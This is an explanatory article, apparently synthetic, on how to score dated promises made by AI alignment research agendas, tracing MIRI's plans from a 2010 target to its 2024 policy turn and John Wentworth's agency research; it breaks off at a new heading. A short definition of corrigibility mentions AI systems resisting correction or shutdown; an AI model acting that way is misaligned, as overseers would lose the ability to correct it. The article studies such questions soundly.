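# Published timelines of alignment research agendas and how they fared

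## How to score a dated research claim

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who run them. Researchers tend to work within agendas, each a research programme with its own account of how its results would make advanced AI safe. One group might look for a mathematical theory of how any reasoning system makes decisions, while another might try to copy a human brain in software. Proponents of several agendas have published dates for milestones, including a "friendly" AI by about 2010, the computing power for brain emulation by 2019, and a demonstration of safeguarded AI by the end of 2027.

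### Two clocks

A programme can miss its own date, or it can meet that date and still deliver after the AI systems it set out to make safe are in use. Proponents choose the date they publish, but they have little control over when those systems arrive, which depends on AI development as a whole. Suppose a team announces in 2020 that it will have a method for checking an AI's plans by 2030, and delivers it in 2029. The team is a year ahead of its own schedule, but if companies started using the AI systems in question in 2027, the method is two years late. Another team might overrun its date by four years and still deliver in time, because the systems it worried about took even longer to arrive.

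In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years, though his own written estimate minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the Ministry of Education had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

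Alignment research may still be useful if advanced AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems may take over unfinished work, and that people can direct them better in research that people already partly understand. The argument applies more to basic theory than to work with near-term uses. It also links the two timelines, since AI that speeds up research could bring an agenda's results forward. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. It is unclear how far this carries over to alignment, because a conjecture is stated exactly and some alignment theory still lacks an exact statement of its problem.

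### Which claims count

A dated claim is a written, public statement by an agenda's own proponents of when something will or should be done. The date may be explicit or easy to work out. For example, "within ten years" in a 2015 paper means 2025. A critic's paraphrase does not qualify, nor does a remark remembered from a conversation. This rule skews the record towards proponents who were willing to be wrong in public, because an agenda whose proponents never give a date can never be late.

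Claims differ in what their authors commit themselves to, and a miss means something different in each case.

- A **forecast** is what the author expects: "We expect a working verifier by 2030."
- A **target** is what the author aims for: "Our goal is a working verifier by 2030." A team may set a target it has only a modest chance of reaching, so a miss shows less about its judgement than a failed forecast would.
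- A **conditional claim** is what the author expects only if something else happens first: "With twenty researchers, we could have a verifier in five years." If the twenty never arrive, the claim goes untested. Its clock starts when the condition holds.

It matters just as much whether the date applies to an input or an output, because a programme can reach all its input milestones on time and still produce no results. An input milestone is having money, staff, computing power or an organisation in place, such as "ten researchers hired by 2027". An output milestone is a theorem, method, demonstration or working system, such as "a proof that the verifier catches every unsafe plan, by 2029".

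### Outcomes and the overrun ratio

Six labels cover most of what can happen to a claim.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The result arrived as described, by the date |
| Met late | The result arrived as described, after the date |
| Met in part | Some of the result arrived, for instance a method that works only on small systems when the claim was general |
| Changed | Proponents published a new goal or method before the date |
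| Dropped | Work on the result has stopped |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead, or the condition has not come about |

A claim whose date has passed while the team is still working toward it fits none of these categories. It is overdue, and scoring it means measuring by how much.

The overrun ratio is the time a project took divided by the time its proponents promised. A project that was promised in five years and took eight has a ratio of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. If a team promised five years and has delivered nothing after twelve, the final ratio is unknown, but it is at least 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4, and that minimum rises by 0.2 with each further year. The minimum is uninformative before the due date, since a project two years into a five-year plan has a minimum of 0.4 and could still finish early. Where proponents gave a range of years, the ratio uses the longest time in the range, which is the reading most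 generous to them.

The ratio does not reflect scale. A project promised in one year that takes two scores 2.0, as does a project promised in ten years that takes twenty, but the second runs ten years late while AI development continues.

### Unfinished projects

Averaging only the finished projects, and leaving out the others until their results come in, gives a misleading average. Four invented projects, each promised within five years, show why.

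| Project | State | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delivered after 4 years | 0.8 |
| B | Delivered after 6 years | 1.2 |
| C | Nothing after 12 years, work continues | at least 2.4 |
| D | Nothing after 15 years, work continues | at least 3.0 |

The finished projects, A and B, average 1.0, which makes the field look as if it meets its deadlines. Including C and D at their minimum values raises the average to 1.85, which is still too low because both projects are unfinished.

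Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the event being counted. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients whose true median time to the event was 25. On average, just under a third of cases were cut off before the event. Excluding those cases gave a median of 22.06, while the standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gave 25.09. The estimator counts an unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Each time an event happens, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of remaining cases that did not have the event. For the four projects, this gives 3/4 after A delivers and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 after B delivers. Half the projects are still open at 1.2 times the promised duration, and beyond that point the data don't show when, or whether, the rest will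 finish. Plain lower bounds suit alignment agendas better than a fitted curve, which would suggest too much precision for cases so few and so unlike one another.

The estimator assumes that the event can still happen. If project D's team disbands, its result is no longer pending. Alligon and colleagues call this a competing risk, an event that rules out the one of interest. In their example, which uses data on stem-cell transplants, the five-year probability of relapse was 0.515 when patients who died were treated as though they might still relapse, and 0.316 when death was counted properly. Similarly, a table that listed dropped programmes as overdue would overstate how many results are still on their way. Dropping a project therefore ends its ratio, and D's entry would read "dropped after fifteen years".

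### The planning fallacy and its limits

Some lateness is ordinary. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) among 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would submit, as well as the dates they would submit if everything went as well as it possibly could and as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

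On average, the students' best estimate was 33.9 days, and they took 55.5, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. Only 11 of the 37 (29.7%) finished by the date of their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The 55.5-day average is too low because, as projects C and D illustrate, it leaves out unfinished work: four students had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who named later dates did tend to finish later. Even badly biased dates can therefore help predict which of two projects will take longer.

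In a second study from the same paper, 62 students had outside deadlines for their coursework; 80.6% finished by the deadline, but only 38.7% finished by the date they had predicted. A funder's end date may therefore affect a team more than the date in its own manifesto. In another of the paper's studies, observers predicted when somebody else would finish a task. The people doing the task had predicted 5.5 days on average and the observers predicted 8.5, but the actual average was 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic and, overall, no more accurate, so a critic's date for an agenda may be no more reliable than the team's own.

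Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's research review, *Time Predictions* (2018), found that, across all tasks, people overestimated the time needed as often as they underestimated it. Overruns appeared in larger jobs, with a median of about 20% for software projects of at least 100 work hours. The review also points to a selection effect. People are more likely to start a project when they underestimate the work, and nobody checks the estimates for projects that never began. Research agendas that found founders and funders have probably been selected in a similar way.

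All this applies only partly to open research problems. The Waterloo students were close to finishing a kind of task that many earlier students had completed. An open problem may have no solution, or none that anyone can reach with present ideas, in which case no allowance for delay would be long enough.

Mathematics offers a rough comparison. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures drawn from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. When the Kaplan–Meier method is used to account for conjectures still open, the waiting times fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or roughly a 6% chance of resolution in any given decade. On this curve, a conjecture open for fifty years is no more likely to be resolved in the next decade than a new one. By contrast, a student three weeks behind with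 a thesis is probably nearly done.

Bergal warns that the sample is skewed, since very hard problems become famous for being hard and people may forget old ones that nobody solved. The comparison is also loose because a disproof resolves a conjecture, but a proof that a promised safety method cannot exist leaves its proponents without the method. So an overrun ratio of 1.6 is unremarkable for a task whose steps are known. For an open problem, a much larger ratio may show only that nobody had grounds to give a date, in which case the forecast should be criticised for its confidence.

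### Earliest years and changes of plan

Roadmaps often name the earliest year something could become feasible, and readers tend to take that year as a promise. This confusion is common even in small, routine work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe asking software developers what they had meant by an estimate they had just given. 37% said the time needed if nothing unexpected happened, 27% said the most likely time, and 22% did not know. The word "can" adds to the confusion, because someone who says a job can be finished in five days is usually thinking of an extreme case, while the listener usually takes it as a likely one.

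Their example of a drive to work shows how much honest estimates can differ. The most common journey takes about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of journeys take that long or less, because delays can lengthen a trip much more than luck can shorten it. To be 90% sure of arriving on time, the driver has to allow 55 minutes. Hardly any journeys take less than about 20 minutes, and an earliest feasible year is an estimate of this last kind. It means "not before", so a result that arrives earlier would refute it, but one that arrives much later, or never, would not. Such a year therefore gets no overrun ratio, and it deserves little credit as a forecast because so few outcomes could prove it wrong. If the roadmap ties the year to an ingredient such as computing power, that ingredient is an input milestone, and its arrival can be checked separately.

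Scoring a pivot takes more judgement. A pivot is a published change to a programme's goal or method before the original date arrives, and labelling it "changed" doesn't settle whether it was a success or a failure. A team might promise a proof technique in five years, then announce in the third that it will build a testing tool instead. If it has found and published a reason why the technique cannot work on large systems, it has learned something and saved itself two years. If its funder withdrew, the change reflects the loss of money more than the merits of the idea. The team may also have switched because the tool is easier to build, in which case the pivot conceals a miss. Or AI progress may have made five years too long to wait.

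To tell these apart, a scorer needs the team's stated reasons, the evidence it had at the time, and a judgment about whether the new goal would still serve the old one's purpose. If the new goal comes with a date, it starts a new ratio. The scorer also keeps the years since the first promise on record, because otherwise a team could promise results in five years, change its goal every four, and never count as late.

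## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from a friendly AI by 2010 to giving up on its own schedule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first planned to build a smarter-than-human AI with a small team in about ten years. The institute later took up agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. Since 2024 its top priority has been to persuade the public and governments that AI development has to slow down. The institute initially named a year by which it would finish the machine, but later predicted, at most, how much progress a year of research would bring.

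### A deadline that became a forecast

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), written when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for creating a smarter-than-human intelligence, which he called the Singularity, and added that 2005 would be better. He chose 2010 as a deadline, not as the most likely date, because he thought AI had to arrive before more destructive technologies did. He most feared nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom, because he expected people to use it to make weapons that could destroy humanity. Garfinkel's critique of Yudkowsky's forecasts, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), quotes an essay last updated in 1999 in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010". His deadline for AI therefore depended on a nanotechnology forecast that turned out to be wrong.

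The method was to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each improvement to help make the next. Yudkowsky thought the job was too big for one small project, so he wanted volunteers to write the core architecture as open-source software, with a new programming language, Flare, to support it. Companies would adopt it to find bugs and cut the cost of software, and the resulting industry would supply programmers and computing power. A nonprofit would pay one or two developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later. He warned that this might not be enough to reach the goal in 2005 or 2010, though he thought it probably would be with unlimited time.

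Yudkowsky dropped most of this plan after little more than a year. Once the institute existed, he added a note marking much of the document as obsolete. A private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. He grew more confident about the date even though the new plan gave up most of the outside help he had counted on.

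By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating roughly the same years as a forecast. Garfinkel, a critic, quotes a statement that the team's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky gave the same years himself that October in a mailing-list message, *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), describing his estimate as a curve that peaks at 2008–2010 and falls below 5% at 2005 and at 2020. He attached two conditions, both of which held: world events would go on more or less as usual, with no nuclear war for instance, and there would be a Singularity Institute.

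It is unclear whether 5% means the chance in a single year or the total chance of any later date. If it means the total, Yudkowsky put the chance of a date after 2020 below 5%. If it means the chance in a single year, he could have put the total much higher. Neither the institute nor anyone else had a smarter-than-human AI during the peak years or by the end of 2020.

Yudkowsky's shift from treating 2010 as a target to treating it as a forecast is more revealing than the fact that he missed it. In 1999 he said he chose 2010 because he thought the world could not safely wait longer. Two years later he placed 2010 within the most likely period, and he had attributed his new optimism to progress in his own understanding of the design. Kahneman's textbook team made the same kind of estimate from inside its project.

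### What the early institute built

The institute's early output consisted mainly of documents, and one of them grew far beyond its planned size. In September 2000 Yudkowsky took what he called a bit of time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a paper on designing a seed AI, to write a "small subpaper" on making such a system friendly. He announced a first version in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). It had taken eight months and ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the parent paper. He had promised no date, so an overrun ratio can't be calculated, but misjudging a subpaper this badly suggests he had weak grounds for predicting when machine intelligence would arrive.

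The subpaper grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out the design features and cognitive architecture that Yudkowsky thought would make an AI benevolent. No working system accompanied the design. Flare was more concrete, and its developers wrote in 2001 that they expected to solve problems with it that no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel thinks they were substantially overconfident, and he knows of no promising later work that builds on *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He admits that he only skimmed that paper and did not evaluate Flare, so his judgment of their quality is weak evidence. Still, the institute did not produce the working AI that was its goal.

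Yudkowsky's own judgement was harsher than Garfinkel's. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls reviewing his 1997 AI proposals in late 2002. He had argued for pressing ahead at full speed, and he now believed that doing so would have killed him and everyone else. He decided to stop until he knew how to proceed safely, which he writes was difficult because AI builders lose status when they admit that they are not ready to write code. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky has since disavowed all his work from before 2003.

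In a recruitment page that Garfinkel dates to 2005 or earlier, Yudkowsky was still looking for a few brilliant programmers to build a seed AI from a newer theory, but he now thought a theory of friendliness had to come first. The 2010 target is therefore best labelled "changed". The change came about three years into a ten-year plan, although the essay explaining it appeared only in 2008. Yudkowsky's reason passes the test for a worthwhile pivot, since he had found a serious flaw in the plan. But he also concedes that he had no code ready to run, and the institute would have missed the target even without the pivot.

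The new order of work created a different timing problem. In the comments under the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. If so, a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be the one to build that AI. Another commenter replied that the two results might still be combined if they arrived at about the same time.

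Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and later regretted not explaining in the post how he had chosen them. A critic replied to him that people with clean records have often made no large claims, and that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky as a thinker, but it does less to excuse the 2001 forecast, because that forecast concerned the project the institute existed to carry out.

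### The 2014 agenda: six problems and a hope

A decade later the institute was publishing mathematics. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* came out in late 2014 and early 2015. Soares became head of the institute in 2015, and Fallenstein was one of its three full-time researchers at the start of that year. Their agenda listed problems that they thought researchers would have to understand before anyone could build a safe AI, but it did not describe how to build one.

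- **Logical uncertainty** is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or disprove. Ordinary probability theory assumes that the reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it believes.
- **Realistic world-models**, or naturalized induction, concern how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself, when standard theories place the learner outside the world it observes.
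- **Decision theory** asks which available action is best. For a computer program this includes an awkward question: what would have happened if the program had given a different output, when its code allows only one?
- **Vingean reflection** concerns how a system can trust a smarter successor whose reasoning it cannot follow step by step. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge.
- **Corrigibility** is the property of letting operators correct the system or switch it off, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. It was the main topic under a wider heading, error tolerance.
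- **Value learning**, which the agenda treats under value specification, is the problem of getting a system to learn what people want when nobody can write it all down.

The agenda had a section on why to start now, but the closest thing to a date came from Soares. In an online question session in 2015, he named five big open problems, which largely overlap with this list, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. This was a hope rather than a target, and serious progress on one of the five problems would be far from solving them all. By the autumn of 2016 he considered the hope fulfilled, because he thought one new result was serious progress on two of the problems and possibly a third.

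### The institute grades itself

For two years the institute compared its progress on each problem with what it had expected, which is unusual among research groups. The results below are from MIRI's *2015 in Review* (2016) and *2016 in Review* (2017), both by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon.

| Problem | Predicted for 2015 | Grade for 2015 | Predicted for 2016 | Grade for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
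| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | modest | sizable | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest | modest | limited | modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest | limited |
| Value specification | limited | limited | modest | weak to modest |

Of the ten predictions, five matched the grade, two were too low and three were too high. They show no strong bias towards optimism, unlike the thesis students' dates and the institute's own 2001 forecast. The horizon was short, and "modest" and "sizable" could describe a wide range of results.

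The predictions also came out late. Bourgon published the 2015 expectations in July 2016, seven months after the year they covered had ended. Soares published his predictions for 2016 that August, in MIRI's strategy post for the coming year. He said he had made them earlier in the year and promised to publish future ones early. His prediction for logical uncertainty was "sizable", and in the same post he announced that a sizable result on that problem was on its way. He may well have made the prediction in January, but outsiders can't check, so a sceptic can reasonably disregard it.

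All three shortfalls were in error tolerance and value specification, the parts of the agenda closest to whether an AI will accept correction and pursue what people want, while both pleasant surprises were in the theory of reasoning. Bourgon wrote that corrigibility might have seen no progress in 2015 because the problem was harder than the institute had thought, or because it had to wait for a better theory of logical uncertainty, which would let researchers model an AI that knows its operators are unsure of their own preferences. By the middle of 2016, new results on logical uncertainty had made him more optimistic. Soares again predicted modest progress, but the grade at the end of the year was again "limited".

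This second shortfall came even though the institute had planned to do more on both problems that year. Jessica Taylor was leading a new programme on them, aimed at systems similar to present-day machine learning, and Soares expected it to take about half the research effort. Bourgon wrote that the investigations were still very preliminary and that staff had spent much of the year writing up results and proposals. Soares counted the time spent on write-ups among the institute's main errors of 2016.

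Vingean reflection, by contrast, progressed sooner than expected. The institute had seen no major advance on it since late 2012, and Soares expected little in 2016 because he thought other tools had to come first. Then a result from a related problem turned out to solve several of its open questions. The long wait had been a poor predictor of when progress would come, as it was for Bergal's mathematical conjectures, and a date set in 2014 for solving any one of these problems would have had little value.

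Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, provided an outside check on the institute's self-assessments when it commissioned and compiled *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). For one of the papers, on how a formal system can trust another that reasons in the same way, it collected one external review and two internal ones. Bourgon described the reviews as generally quite critical and reported that the funder had reservations about both the agenda and the progress to date. Open Philanthropy still gave the institute $500,000 for one year, but MIRI told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement. The funder was therefore less impressed than the institute, which had rated its 2016 progress on its leading problem as sizable, although the reviews covered earlier papers and not the main result of that year.

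### Logical induction

That result was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in September 2016. Bourgon called it possibly the institute's most significant technical result to date.

Logical induction grew out of a distinction the researchers had drawn the year before between two demands on a reasoner's probabilities, which Bourgon explains in the 2015 review. The first is to respect known logical relations. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to no more than 1, even if nobody has run the computation. The second is to respect observed patterns. A reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even without a proof. The team had an algorithm for each demand, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found a single criterion that covers both demands.

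The criterion treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner quotes a price Pₙ(φ), at which anyone may buy or sell, and a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Meanwhile a slow, reliable process proves more and more theorems. A trader is a program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time each day and decides how many shares to buy or sell, with orders that vary smoothly as prices change. If it buys Tᵢ(φ) shares on day i, with negative numbers for sales, its net worth on day n in a possible world W is

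Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where the sum runs over all sentences and all days up to n, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. The worlds that count on day n are those that fit everything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth over all days never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. The reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no such trader can exploit it.

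Both demands follow from this condition. Suppose the prices for "the output is 3" and "the output is 7" kept adding up to $1.10. A trader could sell one share of each, pay out at most $1, and keep at least 10 cents every time. Or suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is 7" at 8 cents as n grew. If 7 turns up a tenth of the time, a trader could grow rich by repeatedly buying small, careful amounts. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some quick method predicts the digits better.

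Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their construction lists all the eligible traders and merges them into one, capping how much each can lose. Every day it searches for prices at which the merged trader can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Because orders vary smoothly with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. No individual trader can get rich, since the merged trader cannot.

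They then derived many consequences. The prices converge to values that obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner eventually prices the nth theorem near $1 by step n, however long the proofs take. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Finally, it learns to trust its future judgement, which helped with Vingean reflection.

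The construction can't be used in an AI system because it needs an impossible amount of computation even for modest problems. Its guarantees also concern the long run and set no useful deadline, so a reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion. And the theory covers only beliefs, not goals, so it offers no direct help with corrigibility or value learning. Still, the result turned a vague question about mathematical belief into an exact one and answered it in principle. That makes it a theoretical output milestone, reached well within Soares's five years. An engineering milestone would require a fast approximation with guarantees that hold by a known time.

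### Theory after 2016

The institute's researchers continued to publish new frameworks, though no more annual tables of predictions accompany them here.

- **Functional decision theory** (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of the mathematical function that it computes. Its choice then also settles what exact copies of it do and what accurate predictors expect.
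- **Embedded agency** (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, collects the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The two enlarged it in 2020.
- **Cartesian frames** (2020), by Garrabrant, drop the assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment and treat that boundary as one way among several of dividing up a situation.
- **Infra-Bayesianism** (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the learner can consider.
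- **Finite factored sets** (2021), also by Garrabrant, offer a way to work out which events come before others from patterns of independence between them.

Most of these are better ways to state a problem, which the institute considered a result in itself. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's end-of-year review, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that progress can stall because researchers lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. A new framework is hard to score as early or late unless someone said beforehand what it was supposed to make possible. Elsewhere in the field, John Wentworth had a ten-to-fifteen-year plan for related questions about agency.

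### Three years of unpublished research

From 2017 the institute's leaders were more excited about a new set of research directions than about this public theory, and they kept the results of the new work private by default. In a 2018 post they described its aims as "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and working out parts of cognition that could be very transparent. Soares later said that the idea behind the project he cared about most was to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks.

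The institute nearly met its hiring target. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten new research staff in two years. MIRI (2019) told donors that it had added eight by December 2019 and that a ninth was due to start in February. The institute raised about $2.3 million in 2016 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, part of it on moving staff during the pandemic.

In December 2019 MIRI's leaders still felt that they were making "steady progress", though the concrete results had disappointed them. A year later, Soares wrote in the 2020 review that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting that the research had produced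 less concrete progress than expected and that the institute was scaling it back. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or looked for something new.

Soares wrote that part of the reason was that the work was moving too slowly, given when he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive. He described the whole field as working under a deadline. He thought a group moving too slowly to meet it should give up and look for a project with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI systems.

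The announcements of these directions gave no completion date, so there is no overrun ratio to calculate. The right label is "dropped", since the institute abandoned them after about three years because of when it expected AGI to arrive.

Dropping a line of work that is not going to succeed is good practice, and few groups announce it so bluntly. But secrecy limits what others can learn from the announcement. If a published proof technique fails, other researchers can study where it failed and avoid the same route. Here they know only that several capable people spent three years on something and lost hope, and that even Soares could not identify the cause. Outsiders also cannot tell whether giving up after three years was premature. Some staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

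The project was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent while the leading AI companies were building everything on it. Even if the project had finished its theory sooner, using it would have required those companies to change methods, or someone else to catch up with them by a different one.

### The 2024 strategy

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, published the institute's new mission and strategy. MIRI (2024) considered it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, which it expected to follow from losing control of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. In it, the institute also expressed limited optimism because international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time had come to look relatively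 more promising.

MIRI was comparing two routes that both seemed unlikely to succeed. Research looked less promising than it had before, while politics looked more promising because the release of ChatGPT had made people willing to discuss extinction risk. An organisation that was equally pessimistic about research but saw no opening in politics might have continued its mathematical work.

The January statement is also a forecast, and like many others in this field, it gives no year by which alignment research would have to succeed. The passing of a particular date therefore cannot prove it wrong, but it would be wrong if researchers solved the problem in time.

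The institute continued some research at first. Later in 2024, a member of its communications staff said the work of MIRI (2024) included a new technical governance team and some alignment research, "though much less than before". The agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to continue independently. At the end of the year, MIRI had reserves for about two more years and was continuing with the new strategy. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing for an international ban on building superhuman AI. Twenty-six years earlier, Yudkowsky had called for developing AI at full speed to outrun nanotechnology.

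### Was it always a long shot?

Defenders of the institute can say that this criticism holds it to a promise it never made. On their account, agent foundations was a long shot from the start, worth trying because so few others were trying it, and one of its aims was to make confused problems precise. This defence holds only to the extent that the institute described the work this way before the results were in.

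The early timelines were not presented as long shots. The 1999 plan included cautions about funding, and Yudkowsky disclaimed any authority for it. But the early forecasts included the phrase "probably around 2008 or 2010" and a probability curve that peaked in those years.

The defence mostly holds for the 2014 agenda. Part of its closing discussion is headed "Toward a Formal Understanding of the Problem", so clarification was a declared aim rather than a later excuse. Soares predicted limited, modest or sizable progress, and at most hoped for serious progress on one problem in five years. In his strategy post of August 2016, he said it was hard to tell whether the new machine learning programme would bring any big breakthroughs. The published wording for the 2017 directions was just as careful, with verbs such as "seeking" and "experimenting" that commit a group only to effort.

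Outsiders can also check whether a problem has been clarified. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, and two years later there was one, with theorems. The two annual reviews contain no comparable success on corrigibility, and the institute twice predicted more progress on it than it made. The institute therefore partly met its aim of making problems precise, and did best where the problem was already closest to ordinary mathematics.

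But precision was only part of the purpose. In the same August 2016 post, Soares wrote that the institute's goal was to ensure that the alignment problem gets solved, by itself or by another group. That goal has an implicit deadline, the arrival of AGI. When Soares reviewed the unpublished directions in 2020, he judged them too slow to meet it, and did not defend them as a long shot that had clarified the question.

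## A ten-to-fifteen-year plan for understanding agency: John Wentworth's yearly updates

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who now works mostly with David Lorell, shares MIRI's old view that nobody yet understands agents well enough to build a safe one. He set out his approach in *The Plan* (December 2021) and has published a progress report at the end of every year since.

### What the ten to fifteen years refers to

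In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave a median estimate of ten to fifteen years until AGI, which he called a gut estimate, and put his odds of finishing before then at better than even. He never named a year for the finished work, so his deadline depends on when AGI arrives. People often describe this instead as a plan to solve alignment in ten to fifteen years. The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast did so, with the same odds, in the blurb for its interview with him, *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023).

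A year later, *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) gave Wentworth's original private estimate of how long the work would take. He had expected to need eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for making the theory work in practice, with some overlap. That points to the end of 2029. His public odds were meant to be more cautious, allowing for the planning fallacy. Readers have to take his word for the original eight years, as they did for Soares's late predictions at MIRI, but the remaining seven have been on record since December 2022.

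In *The Plan*, Wentworth also expected alignment research to move within about five years, or by around December 2026, from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. At the very least, he expected to have a workable approach of his own by then, whether or not anyone else adopted it.

### The steps, and how the second one changed

The first step is to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as whether a bacterium has goals, what kind of mathematical object a human value is, and how to tell what a trained neural network is trying to do by inspecting it. The second step was originally "ambitious value learning", building an AI that correctly learns what humans value and then pursues it. If AGI seemed 18 to 24 months away, Wentworth would stop theorising and build the best thing he could from what he understood by then.

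Wentworth expected to make faster progress than MIRI because he thought it had asked too narrow a question. MIRI had studied how a program could prove things about a successor program. He saw the same problem as a first model of evolution, in which things copy themselves with small errors. With that framing, researchers can check a theory of agents against bacteria, cats and markets as well as AI.

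The second step changed within a year. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, from October 2022, Wentworth wrote that he no longer aimed directly at human values, though his research agenda looked much the same. A conversation with Yudkowsky had persuaded him that specifying human values would also require solving the mathematical problems of corrigibility. He now wanted to find out which target an AI's own concepts could express most naturally. By *The Plan − 2023 Version*, the second step was to look through the AI's internal concepts for a suitable target and write it into the part of the system that searches for plans.

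This was a reasoned change, and it left the first step as it was. It also broadened what would count as success, so his odds from different years are for slightly different outcomes.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has spent most of his time on one part of the first step, a theory of abstraction. A cup of tea contains trillions of trillions of molecules, but someone across the room deciding whether to drink it needs to know only how hot it is, how full the cup is and where it stands. The **natural abstraction hypothesis** holds that most of the physical world is like this. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Wentworth publishes, gives his definition: the information about a system that matters far away is a small summary of it, these summaries are the concepts people use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

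We can expect this of a gas because each collision between two molecules increases any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds. Soon, the only facts that still help predict the gas are those that collisions don't change, such as its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth (2025) points out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that a superintelligence with any uncertainty about the starting conditions would have to rely on the same few numbers.

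If the hypothesis holds for the things people care about, an AI will have concepts that match human ones, and researchers could hope to find them. Shared concepts alone would not make the AI safe, and Wentworth gave roughly a 10% chance that adding ordinary training on human feedback would be enough, because human raters make systematic errors that an AI trained on their ratings would also learn.

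### Natural latents

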